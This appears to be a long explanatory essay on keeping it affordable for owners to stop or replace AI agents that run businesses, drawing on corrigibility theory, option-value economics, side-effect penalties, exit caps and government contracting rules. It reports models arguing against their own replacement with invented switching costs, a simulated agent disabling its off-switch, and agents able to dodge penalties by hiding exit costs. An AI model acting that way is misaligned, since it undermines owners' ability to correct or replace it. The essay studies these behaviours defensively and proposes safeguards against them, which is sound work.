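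An agent that doesn't mind being stopped won't pay extra to keep stopping affordable. Soares and colleagues prove that, until such an agent learns whether the programmers have pressed the stop button, it behaves exactly as if it believed they never would. In the rental example, it compares $270,000 with $324,000 and signs the lease because it is cheaper, even if it knows that the owner will probably close the shop after six months.

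Their example is an agent that writes the software for machinery on a building site. It would not go to even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop safely when the programmers press the shutdown button. They also point out that "shutting down" has no obvious meaning once an agent has started constructing a building. Stopping the machinery immediately could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

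These proofs concern ideal agents that always choose the action with the highest expected score. Agents built on language models may not behave so consistently. The proofs therefore identify incentives an agent could have, but it takes experiments to learn whether real agents act on them.

### Claimed switching costs

No study appears to have found an AI agent creating real exit costs in order to avoid being stopped. The nearest evidence concerns exit costs that models only claimed. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), 23 models decided whether a company should replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed successor.

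The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the successor. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering. When playing the current system, models with high rates often cited switching costs and operational risks that the prompt had not mentioned, but they dismissed such costs as negligible when playing the successor.

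Keeping the current system can be reasonable when the improvement is tiny, and models judging as outsiders often chose to keep it. But the outsiders' verdicts consistently matched the successors' verdicts, while in the most inconsistent models they matched the current systems' verdicts poorly or not at all. The bias therefore came mostly from models arguing against their own replacement. It persisted in a version where the current system was a known security risk.

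Telling one Qwen model to accept replacement cut its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%, and a version of the model that reasons before answering had a rate of 33.2% without that instruction. But a low rate doesn't guarantee good judgment. When Migliarini and colleagues used real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores.

The models were playing roles the researchers had assigned, so some may have argued for their side as a debater would. They also could not sign contracts or write software that a successor would struggle to use. Still, the results suggest that an owner should be careful about asking an agent what replacing it would cost. Similar caution was needed with HS2 Ltd's estimate of the cost of cancelling its own railway.

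In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could offer an agent a one-month contract and a three-year contract at the same monthly price, and vary what it knows about the coming renewal of its mandate. An agent trying only to save money would have no reason to prefer three years. An agent sticking with a failing plan would choose the longer contract more often after a long record of work on that plan, while one trying to avoid being stopped would do so more often when it expected the renewal to go badly. It would help to hide the choice among dozens of routine purchases, because some of the models that Migliarini and colleagues tested seemed to realize they were in an experiment.

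## How an agent can keep stopping affordable

An agent that isn't trying to stay in charge may still sign a three-year lease, because it costs less than a shorter one if the shop survives. To choose better, the agent has to count the value of the owner's freedom to stop. Economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out how to calculate that value in the 1970s.

### The value of waiting

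In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that it can be right to delay an irreversible development even when it looks profitable on average. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997) restated the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* as a choice over two periods.

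Suppose that developing a piece of land will bring benefits of 10 in the second period. Leaving it wild will bring either 0 or 16, with equal probability, and nobody will know which until that period begins. Someone who must decide now will develop the land, because 10 is more than the average of 8. If they can wait, they can develop the land if leaving it wild would bring 0 and leave it wild if that would bring 16. The average benefit is then 13 instead of 10, so keeping the choice open is worth 3. Waiting is better unless developing the land now would bring at least 3 more in the first period.

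If D and W are the second-period benefits of developed and wild land, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true, the option value is

E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W]).

This value can't be negative, because a person who learns something useless can ignore it. Fisher points out that the value also doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk. The same formula gives the $80,000 value of a review in the earlier example of an uncertain venture.

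The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, points out that the argument for waiting also depends on the chance of learning more. Waiting has no benefit if no new information can arrive.

### A lease with a review after six months

Suppose an agent can rent a shop for 36 months at $7,500 a month, or month by month at $9,500, and the owner will review the venture after six months. If the agent signs the lease and the owner closes the shop at the review, 30 months of rent, or $225,000, will remain on the lease. Assume that the owner would lose half of that, $112,500, before the landlord found another tenant, and that the landlord will still offer the 36-month lease after the review.

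Renting by the month until the review costs an extra $12,000 but saves $112,500 if the owner closes. It is therefore the better choice when the chance of closing is above 12,000 / 112,500, or about 11%. The table shows the average cost of each choice, compared with a lease that runs its full term.

| Chance of closing at the review | Sign the lease now | Rent by the month, then sign the lease | Rent by the month throughout |
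|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,625 | $12,000 | $69,000 |
| 10% | $11,250 | $12,000 | $66,000 |
| 20% | $22,500 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 40% | $45,000 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| 50% | $56,250 | $12,000 | $42,000 |

The last column applies if the landlord withdraws the long lease. Renting by the month is then better only if the chance of closing is above 42%, so the agent should ask for a written promise that the lease will still be available. At a 20% chance of closing, that promise is worth up to $10,500. A break clause that let the owner leave the long lease free of charge at the review would serve the same purpose as the monthly tenancy, and would be better if the clause cost less than $12,000.

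The 11% figure applies if the news is bad enough that the owner would close even with a lease. If staying open would lose only $50,000, an owner with a lease would stay open and take that loss. The monthly tenancy would then save $50,000 instead of $112,500, so the chance of such news would have to be above 24% to justify the extra rent.

None of these figures depends on how well the shop might do. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. In the version published in 1983, he called one consequence the "bad news principle", which says that only the possible bad outcomes affect the value of waiting, because in the good ones the investor would have gone ahead anyway.

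The agent also has to make sure the owner can learn something before the review. If fitting out the shop takes five months, the owner will see only one month of sales by then, and will have paid the extra rent for very little evidence. In Fisher's model, the facts about the land arrive whatever anyone does in the first period, but sales figures arrive only if somebody sells something. An agent could run a weekend market stall for two months before renting a shop, a small commitment that would produce real evidence.

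Many commitments are a matter of degree, such as how large a shop to rent. Economists proved the original result for all-or-nothing choices, and later work suggested that it often failed for others. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. In one of their examples, a firm buys machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can't easily replace machines, the firm may buy more machinery when it expects to learn the price, so that it can expand if the price is high. This still fits the original result under their broader definition of flexibility. A slightly larger shop could likewise be the more flexible choice.

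The calculation depends heavily on the chance of closing, and an agent may be a poor judge of that. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which its owners thought unlikely. An agent that puts the chance of closing at 5% will sign the lease. If the true chance is 20%, that mistake costs the owner $10,500 on average. Having the owner supply the figure would be safer, perhaps based on how often similar shops close.

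### Working towards a review

The simplest way for an agent to keep contracts cheap to end is to have them expire on the review date or soon after. It can order supplies for six months at a time and arrange for two leases to end together. If a contract renews automatically, the agent can ask the owner before the notice deadline whether to renew it, instead of waiting for the review. It could also give notice and sign up again after the review, if the risk of paying for an unwanted year outweighs the loss of the current price.

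In the 2026 working paper *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage proposes written instructions for an agent that works for a company's finance chief. In one example, the agent has to flag any vendor renewal above a 5% threshold. Late one night, the executive who set that rule tells it to push one through, and the agent records the conflict. Under the sample instructions, it shows the executive the earlier commitment, the evidence and the financial consequence, then asks what has changed since the rule was set instead of just asking for confirmation. The proposal has no test results, but it would suit a shop owner who tends to approve whatever arrives at the end of the day.

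Sometimes an agent can undo a purchase. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe "rollbacks", systems that void or reverse an agent's actions, as a bank does with a fraudulent payment. They expect some sellers to resist, since a merchant can't predict demand if customers' agents keep cancelling. They also warn that people may supervise their agents less if mistakes seem easy to reverse. An agent should therefore expect to pay for a right to cancel and compare the price with the expected loss, as with the lease.

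Employment terms that make stopping cheap for the owner can shift the loss to the workers. Someone on a week's notice costs little to dismiss but still loses the job. The agent can at least tell applicants when the owner will review the shop, and offer higher pay or set aside notice money to compensate for the insecurity. An agent that doesn't count these payments will underestimate what flexible staffing costs.

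An agent needs to attach conditions to its promises, as in the announcement that told artists about the January decision. It also needs to keep some cash to cover refunds on money it takes in advance. When Mona sold 300 coffee codes for $952, it could have kept the payment in a separate account and released about $3 each time a customer used a code. The café could then have closed at any time and refunded the rest.

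Handover notes keep the agent replaceable. The agent should register accounts in the owner's name, list its promises, and record the reason for each decision as it makes it. Once a month, the owner could give a second agent only the notes and ask it to draft next week's order. The second agent's mistakes would show what the notes were missing. In the earlier example, the cost of replacing an agent rose by $3,000 a month. If notes cost $500 a month and halved that increase, they would save money on average if the chance of replacing the agent was above one in three. They would also help an agent that forgets its own rules, as Luna did.

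An agent needs to plan for unfinished work. Suppose it is writing ten small programs for a shop. Each costs $20,000 to write and will be worth $25,000 by itself once it works, and the agent will spend $120,000 before the review. It could work on all ten at once and have each one 60% complete by then, or it could finish six and leave four unstarted. If all goes well, the final result is the same either way.

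Suppose the review shows that the programs are worth only $17,500 each. With ten unfinished programs, the owner should spend the remaining $80,000 to get $175,000 of software, and will lose $25,000 on the whole project. With six finished programs, the owner should stop and lose $15,000, because each remaining program would cost more than it is worth. If the programs are worth only $7,500 each, the owner should stop in both cases, but will lose $120,000 with ten unfinished programs and $75,000 with six finished ones.

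Some projects don't divide so neatly. A half-built bridge is useless, and an agent that finishes programs one at a time may have to rewrite parts of them later. The agent can still look for a stage where the work has some value to someone else. For example, a café with sound walls and working electricity is easier to let than one with cables hanging from the ceiling.

In the last weeks before a review, the agent can also put off commitments that would last beyond the review, much as governments do before an election, unless the harm from delay would outweigh the benefit of leaving the owner free to choose.

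### A charge for exit cost

These habits leave the agent to judge how much the owner's freedom is worth. A developer could instead build the price into the agent's objective. For each action it considers, the agent would subtract a charge for the exit cost that the action adds:

score = value to the task − λ × increase in X.

Here X is what the owner would have to pay or lose by closing at the next review, and λ (lambda) is the charge per dollar of X. The owner bears an extra dollar of exit cost only if they stop, so for small commitments λ should equal the chance of stopping. If that chance is 20%, signing the lease adds a charge of $22,500. Renting by the month adds only $12,000 in rent, so the agent does that instead.

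Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, derives a similar charge for developing land and calls it a "shadow tax". It equals the average loss from being stuck with an irreversible decision, counting only the cases in which the decision-maker would want to reverse it. Someone who pays this tax but ignores future learning will make the same choice as someone who plans for it, so an agent would not need to understand option value as long as somebody else set the charge correctly. Graham-Tomasi also distinguishes the tax from the gain from deciding well. In the lease example, the tax is $22,500, but the gain from avoiding the lease is only $10,500 because the monthly tenancy has its own cost.

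A flat price per dollar of exit cost overcharges for large commitments, because each extra dollar matters less as X grows. In the earlier example of an uncertain venture, an exit cost of $300,000 costs the owner $75,000 on average. A flat price of 40 cents per dollar, which is right for the first dollar, would charge $120,000. The flat price would make the agent reject some worthwhile contracts, but it would also prevent early commitments from making later ones look cheap. An owner who distrusts the agent's forecasts might prefer it for that reason.

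No one appears to have published a test of such a charge on an agent that signs contracts. Researchers have tested closely related methods, mostly in small simulated worlds.

### Penalties for lost options

An agent told to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the shortest route. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) instead subtracts from the agent's reward a penalty for how far it has moved the world from a baseline. The agent still makes the omelette because the reward outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but it walks around the vase because saving a few seconds does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

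Their measure, relative reachability, is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world, compared with the baseline. It penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. A simpler measure, based only on how easily the agent can return to the baseline, gives both the maximum penalty. A shop agent under a similarly simple rule would have no reason to prefer a lease with two months left to one with ten years left.

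Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states of the world with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of side goals that it never actually pursues. Before each action, the agent estimates how much the action would change its ability to achieve each side goal, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is

λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing),

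where Qᵢ is the most the agent could expect to achieve on side goal i. The side goals can be random. In one test, five of them were enough to make the agent avoid damage that nobody had told it to avoid. The explanation seems to be that most goals depend on the same things. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many different tasks harder, probably including the one its owner will actually want next.

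The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects someone to switch it off. Hiding would let it achieve more than it could if switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not deter it from hiding.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by some of the researchers who developed relative reachability, proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out tasks it might receive later. This suits a renewal, when the owner may give the agent a new task. A shop agent could be scored on how little it would cost a successor to carry out each of several instructions, such as closing the shop, moving it, or running it with a different agent. This score would include the cost of replacement, which X leaves out.

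Later work has tried to make these methods practical. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a single random side goal in SafeLife, a larger game whose patterns are easy to destroy. The agent still completed its task and avoided many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method from estimates of what the agent could achieve to any scoring function. It also adjusts λ while the agent runs, using a statistical technique that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That could work for an agent's hundreds of small purchases, but it would help less with three-year leases, because an owner may see only one or two of those go wrong.

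### How the penalties fail

An agent that pays for each dollar of exit cost has a reason to move the cost somewhere that nobody measures. For example, it could pay all 36 months of rent in advance. X would then be zero because the owner would owe nothing on closing, but the $225,000 in rent for the months after the review would already be spent. The agent could also replace written contracts with informal promises, or put the risk on staff who can be dismissed without notice. A better measure would include all unrecoverable money that the agent has paid or promised for anything after the review date. It would still leave out losses to other people, such as the artist who turned down a stall elsewhere.

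Researchers have also disagreed about the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began. This makes an agent resist changes that have nothing to do with it. In one of their simulations, set in a sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it.
- The world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Here the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without it.
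- The world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this one step. This avoids both problems, and Turner and colleagues use it too.

The last of these creates a problem with contracts that renew automatically. If a software subscription is about to renew, doing nothing commits the owner to another year, but the agent would not be charged for that because it did exactly what the baseline specifies. For a shop, the baseline would have to count letting a contract renew as a decision to sign it.

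Delayed effects also cause problems. In one simulation by Turner and colleagues, the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps. An agent using a simple version of their method disabled it. The method compared the outcomes of disabling and not disabling the switch only one step later, when the agent would still have been running either way, so the penalty was 1 unit when it should have been about 250. Judging a lease by the bank balance on the day after signing, when only the deposit has been paid, would be a similar mistake. Their remedy is to compare the two outcomes several steps ahead.

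If λ is too high, the agent does nothing useful. When Turner and colleagues raised it above 1, their agent never reached its goal. Reaching the goal would have ended the run and made every side goal impossible, and the penalty for that was larger than the reward.

The same thing can happen with a shop. Suppose the lease is the only one available, the chance of closing is 20%, and the shop is worth $100,000 to the owner before allowing for exit cost. With λ at 0.2, the charge is $22,500 and the agent opens the shop, but raising λ to 1 increases the charge to $112,500, and the agent never opens one. An owner might take a long time to notice this mistake, because an agent that signs nothing always looks safe at a review.

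### Neutral about being stopped, but careful with the owner's money

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims to prove that one agent design accepts correction in a broad range of simulated worlds. But an agent that accepts correction could still sign the three-year lease, since the neutral agent that Soares and colleagues studied plans as if the owner will never stop it.

Making the agent prefer to be stopped would be a poor solution, because it might then run the shop badly on purpose or close it without asking. Turner and colleagues likewise want an agent that accepts shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down.

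The charge on exit cost avoids this because an agent can be indifferent to whether the owner continues or stops, yet still care how much the owner loses in either case. Such an agent gains nothing by pushing the owner to stop, but it has a reason to negotiate the break clause. The chance of stopping has to be set outside the agent's ordinary planning, since an indifferent agent would otherwise plan as if it were zero.

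One objection is that an agent also influences the owner's decision when it makes stopping cheap. In the earlier example, lowering the exit cost from $300,000 to zero raises the chance that the owner will stop from 10% to 40%. But the owner then stops because the venture is losing money, not because of terms the agent chose. A zero exit cost also has no influence if the venture is doing well, whereas a costly lease keeps a bad venture open.

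A stronger objection is that some owners want to be bound. Patients need to know that a clinic will be open next year, and good staff may refuse a job that could end in June. An owner who tends to give up too early might want a lease because it makes quitting harder. It is therefore sensible for the agent to keep stopping affordable by default, but the owner should be able to override this after seeing what it would cost.

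### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish the rules they want their models to follow. Luna runs on Anthropic's models, and Mona has moved to one of OpenAI's, so both sets of rules already apply to agents that manage businesses.

OpenAI's Model Spec has included rules for long-running agents since September 2025. Under these rules, an agent should work within an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, including spending, and when it has to check with the user. The scope should also include a "shutdown timer", after which the agent winds up its activities unless the user explicitly approves more. This is very close to a mandate with a renewal date. Under other rules, the model should keep side effects small, prefer reversible actions, and ask when it is unsure whether the user would accept the consequences.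 It should not pursue goals of its own, such as preserving itself or avoiding shutdown.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment. It asks Claude to stay within what its principals have authorized and to avoid drastic or irreversible actions. Claude should not undermine their ability to correct it or shut it down, or take high-stakes actions that they would forbid if asked. Because waiting for a person can take a lot of time during a long task, the constitution suggests that Claude keep working in the meantime and make its choices clear and easy to reverse, but pause before anything destructive. If Claude finds that no human knows a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close.

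Neither document has a rule about commitments that will bind the principal at a later renewal, though their general rules would cover some of them. An agent that followed either one should probably ask before signing a three-year lease in its owner's name, unless it already had permission to rent a shop. With that permission, the lease would be within its scope, involve no deception and not interfere with the off-switch. The lease is also not clearly irreversible, since the owner could pay to end it. The owner would still owe rent after the shutdown timer ended the agent's work on time.

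The general rules are weaker still against commitments that build up gradually. A single supply order, a friendly email to an artist or a small program without notes would hardly count as drastic, and an agent that paused to ask about each one would be useless. A rule would catch this build-up only if it applied to the running total of what the owner would lose by stopping, and neither document includes an instruction for a model to keep that total.

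## Limits and exit terms a principal can set in advance

Before the mandate starts, an owner can cap the total cost of stopping and set aside the money to cover it, instead of leaving the agent to track that cost. Governments have used similar rules for decades because officials also sign contracts that their successors have to pay for.

### A cap on exit cost

An agent can stay within its spending budget and still commit its owner to far more, as in the earlier example of the six leases. A cap on exit cost limits what the owner would lose by closing at the next review. If a contract would push the total above the cap, the agent needs the owner's approval to sign it.

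The right cap on exit cost depends on how much the venture could lose. In the earlier example of an uncertain venture, continuing could lose at most $400,000. With an exit cost of $100,000, the owner stops at 30% of reviews, compared with 40% without any commitments. So if every result in the range is equally likely, an owner who caps exit cost at a quarter of the worst plausible loss will still stop in three-quarters of the cases where they would have stopped without commitments. An owner whose worst plausible loss is $200,000 could set the cap at $50,000. The owner can set this cap without estimating the chance of closing, which the charge on exit cost requires.

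The total should include money already paid for the period after the review, such as prepaid rent, for the same reason that the charge should. That money will be sunk by the time of the review, but the cap applies earlier, while the owner can still avoid paying it.

A simple ledger is enough to keep the total. For each commitment, it should list the other party, the end date, the last day for giving notice, and the cost of ending the commitment at the review. Closing the shop and replacing the agent need separate columns. For a shop on a monthly tenancy, the costs might look like this:

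| Commitment | Cost of closing the shop | Cost of replacing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly tenancy, one month's notice | $9,500 | $0 |
| Notice pay promised to two workers | $8,000 | $0 |
| Compensation for artists preparing a show | $5,500 | $0 |
| Refunds on vouchers sold in advance | $2,000 | $0 |
| Ordering programs and supplier accounts | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| Unwritten promises and knowledge | $0 | $3,000 |
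| Total | $26,000 | $10,000 |

Nobody will send a bill for the last two commitments, so the owner has to estimate their cost. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, includes a checklist the owner can use. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, regulators judge how hard a technology supplier would be to replace by considering whether real alternatives exist and how much money, time and extra risk it would take to move the data and the work. For the ordering programs, the owner might allow 60 hours of a programmer's time at $100 an hour, plus $1,000 for running the old and new systems side by side.

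The agent can suggest these figures, but somebody else should check them. An agent that wants to sign another contract has a reason to underestimate exit costs, because a low total leaves more room under the cap. An agent that might be replaced could instead overestimate them, like the models that cited switching costs nobody had mentioned to them.

### Five proposals

Suppose the owner has capped the cost of closing at $50,000 and the cost of replacing the agent at $15,000. Current costs leave $24,000 under the first cap and $5,000 under the second. The agent then proposes five new commitments.

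| Proposal | Cash needed now | Added cost of closing | Added cost of replacing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-month lease instead of the monthly tenancy | $7,500 | $103,000 | $0 |
| The same lease, with a right to leave at the review for three months' rent | $7,500 | $13,000 | $0 |
| One-year supply contract with a minimum purchase | $0 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Ovens that cost $20,000 and would resell for $12,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
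| Loyalty program that the agent writes without notes | Almost none | $0 | $6,000 |

The ordinary lease would far exceed the cap. As before, the owner would lose $112,500 on it by closing at the review, but would no longer owe the $9,500 for the monthly tenancy. The lease with a right to leave, the supply contract and the ovens would each fit under the cap alone, but together they would add $33,000, which is too much. The agent could combine the ovens with either contract, but the two contracts together come to $25,000, so it would have to ask the owner to raise the cap by $1,000. The loyalty program is just over the limit for replacing the agent. If good notes would halve the cost to a successor, the agent could write them and go ahead with the program.

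A spending budget would instead discourage the oven purchase most, although it adds less to the cost of closing than any of the other three purchases and contracts.

The check against the cap has to happen outside the agent, before the agent signs or pays. It could fit into the design by Kaul and colleagues, which puts each proposed action through three separate checks, covering the agent's permissions, the owner's rules, and a description of the action from the website or service where it will take place. The strictest verdict applies, so a supplier's lenient terms could not override the owner's cap. The description includes whether the action is reversible, but the owner's system would still have to work out what reversing it would cost.

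### Contracts that the US government can leave

The US government reserves the right to end contracts early through termination for convenience. The standard clause for fixed-price contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), lets an official end all or part of a contract whenever that is in the government's interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong.

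Suppose a contractor has agreed to do a job for $100,000 that will cost it $80,000. It has spent $40,000 and received nothing when the customer pulls out. In an ordinary breach of contract, the contractor could claim $60,000, which is the $40,000 it spent plus the $20,000 profit it would have earned on the whole job. Under termination for convenience, it gets the $40,000 and a fair profit on the work done, perhaps $10,000, plus the reasonable cost of settling its accounts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not allow profit on work the contractor never did. The Congressional Research Service (2015) describes the settlement as partly the price of the government's right to terminate.

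A shop can leave a contract early only if the contract or ordinary law allows it, so its agent would have to negotiate a similar clause in each contract that runs past the next review. Some suppliers will refuse. A landlord would be especially likely to refuse, because the shop would pay only for the months it had used and the landlord would receive no rent while the premises stood empty.

In a multi-year contract, the government can agree in advance on the most it would pay to cancel. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.1* covers contracts of up to five years and requires a cancellation ceiling for each year after the first. The ceiling is the most the contractor can receive if the government cancels the remaining years. It covers one-time costs, such as special tools and training, that the contractor expected to recover over the full term. It normally excludes labor and materials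 for later years.

The regulation gives an example in which one-time costs are 10% of the total price. The government buys 30% of the goods in each of the first two years, 20% in the third, and 10% in each of the last two. If the contract is worth $1 million, the one-time costs are $100,000, and the contractor recovers $30,000 of them in the first year. The ceiling for cancelling is therefore $70,000 before the second year, $40,000 before the third, $20,000 before the fourth and $10,000 before the fifth.

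If government officials do not notify the contractor that money is available for the next year, the contract is cancelled automatically. Many software subscriptions instead renew for another year unless the customer cancels. An agent following the government's example would ask suppliers for a schedule of exit fees that fall over time and for contracts that end unless the owner confirms them.

For most agencies, a ceiling above $20 million also requires written notice to Congress, and officials cannot sign the contract until the 31st day after that notice. An owner could likewise require the agent to give notice of any contract with an exit price above $5,000 and allow a week for objections. The regulation forbids officials to consider the ceiling when they compare bids, but an agent with a cap should compare exit prices, because two suppliers that charge the same price could use up very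 different amounts of the cap.

The government can also buy a single year with options to extend. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that agencies have been adopting, an official must check certain things before using an option, including whether the government still needs the goods, whether the contractor has performed acceptably and whether the price is still fair. An agent could ask a landlord for a one-year lease with two one-year options and leave these checks to its principal.

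### No promises without money

The Antideficiency Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, limits what federal officials can promise as well as what they can spend. They may not take on an obligation larger than the amount available. They also may not sign a contract that commits the government to pay before Congress has provided the money, unless another law allows it.

Under the strict version of this rule, an agent with $100,000 could not sign a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, because it would owe $270,000. The rules for multi-year contracts are more flexible, and under the overhaul text officials must start with enough money to cover either the whole contract or the first year plus any cancellation and termination costs. The first year's rent would be $90,000, so the agent could sign the lease only if leaving after a year cost no more than $10,000, and it could not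 afford a second lease.

Defense agencies do not always budget for the cost of cancelling a contract. If a contract's cancellation ceiling is above $200 million and the budget does not cover it, the agency has to show Congress the ceiling planned for each year, according to a copy of the defense rules on CustomsMobile. An owner who cannot fund a reserve for cancellation could at least ask the agent for the same year-by-year schedule.

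Officials who break the Antideficiency Act can lose their jobs or face prosecution. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, their agency must also report the violation to the president, Congress and the head of GAO. These penalties would do little to deter an AI agent, so the systems through which it signs and pays would have to block any prohibited contract.

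### The weeks before a decision

Australia's caretaker conventions limit new government commitments just before an election. They apply from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the election result is clear or a new government takes office. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions*, ordinary administration continues, but the government avoids major policy decisions, significant appointments and major contracts that could bind its successor.

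Officials decide whether a contract is major by considering its value, whether it is routine, whether it would entrench something politically contentious and whether it needs a minister's approval. If a contract cannot wait, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet suggests consulting the opposition or including a clause that lets the next government end it. If a post cannot stay empty, the minister can make an acting or short-term appointment.

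An agent could follow similar rules for the 30 days before a review. It would keep ordering stock and paying wages, but if the owner was about to decide whether to expand, it would not sign even a cheap lease for a second shop. If the shop needed another worker immediately, the agent could offer a contract that ended two weeks after the review. If a landlord's offer would expire before the review, the agent could ask the owner whether to accept it. Asking the owner is easier than the Australian version, in which ministers consult an opposition that might not win the election and whose agreement they do not need.

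Two features of the conventions would work badly for an agent. They cover decisions but not announcements, so a government may use the period to announce an earlier decision. An agent's announcement can itself create exit costs, so the owner's rule should cover announcements too. Under the guidance, business also continues as usual until the dissolution. A similar rule would allow an agent to sign a ten-year lease on the 31st day before the review, so the owner still needs a cap that applies all year.

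The conventions are not legally binding, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet expects officials to apply them with judgment and common sense. An owner who doubts the agent's judgment could replace some of that discretion with a fixed rule, such as a ban on new commitments above $2,000 that last beyond the review.

### Exit rights for technology

DORA requires financial firms to plan for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical or important functions. Under the text published by Springlex (2022), a firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. It must also identify alternatives and document, test and review its exit plans. The contract must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work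 in-house.

A bank that used a vendor's agent for its payments would probably have to follow these rules. A shop would not, but its owner could ask the vendor for the same transition period. An owner who needs three months to install a new agent could then refuse the renewal and buy three months of limited service, instead of having to choose between renewing the old mandate and running the shop without an agent.

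Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers the right to switch between cloud services. A provider can require at most two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve data. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for the switch itself, but they can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

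A vendor that hosts an agent online would probably count as such a provider, although the law does not mention AI agents. The customer has a right to data it supplied or generated by using the service, but not to the provider's trade secrets. An owner could probably take the order history and the agent's notes, but not the vendor's software for using them. An owner who gives notice at a January 15 review might have to wait until mid-April to complete the switch.

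In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package that would amend DORA and relax some of the Data Act's switching rules for customized services. Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) highlights the proposed DORA amendments in the text.

### Rehearsing the exit

A written exit plan is weak evidence that an owner can leave, because an agent or vendor can write a convincing plan whether or not it would work. Plans also tend to omit what their writers did not know about, such as sign-in codes sent to the agent's own mailbox. Even a complete plan can easily fail. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is only 36%. The Post Office had several plans for moving away from Fujitsu, and the difficulties became clear only when it tried to carry out the plans.

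A shop could test much of its plan by extending the monthly check of the handover notes to a full day. The owner would disconnect the agent one morning and ask the staff or a second agent to pay an invoice, find the agreement with an artist and place an order. The old agent has to be unavailable, or people will ask it for the answers. The owner could then enter the hours lost in the ledger, which would be more accurate than a guess. The owner could also ask the landlord in writing what leaving on the review date would cost.

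A rehearsal cannot cover everything, because the owner cannot practice dismissing people, and a landlord who gives a friendly estimate in May may bargain harder in January. The rehearsal also becomes outdated as the agent signs more contracts and writes more software, so the owner should repeat it before each review.

### A mandate to wind down

At a renewal, an owner who wants to stop can grant a mandate that covers only the wind-down, instead of granting another full mandate or abandoning the shop overnight. The holder could end contracts, return deposits, sell stock and hand over records, but not start anything new. The wind-down mandate should have its own budget and an end date that only the owner can extend.

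The termination clause in US government contracts is a good model for exit terms. Once the contractor receives notice, it must stop the work, place no new orders for it and end the related subcontracts. It must then protect the government's property, hand over finished and half-finished work as directed, and try to sell what is left at prices a government official approves. It has 120 days to list the leftover materials and a year to submit its final claim. (A 2026 proposal would shorten the settlement deadlines, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy.) A small shop could probably finish in 60 days.

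The money should come from a reserve that the owner sets aside at the start and the agent cannot touch. With a cap of $50,000 on the cost of closing and $10,000 for the work of winding down, the owner would need $60,000. The reserve can exclude money the agent has already paid, such as the expected loss on the ovens, because the owner will not have to pay it again. If the money could otherwise earn 4% a year, holding back $60,000 costs $2,400 a year. An owner who cannot spare that much could start with a smaller reserve, set the cap to match, and add money before approving larger commitments.

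A reserve ensures that an owner who decides to stop can pay the exit cost. It does not reduce that cost, because the owner keeps whatever the wind-down does not use. Without a reserve, an owner with $20,000 in the bank and $26,000 to pay on closing might keep a losing shop open to postpone the bills. The owner may also be tempted to spend the reserve on one last attempt to save the venture. An accountant could make that harder by holding the money and releasing it only for closing costs, though the owner could still cancel the arrangement.

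### Who closes the shop

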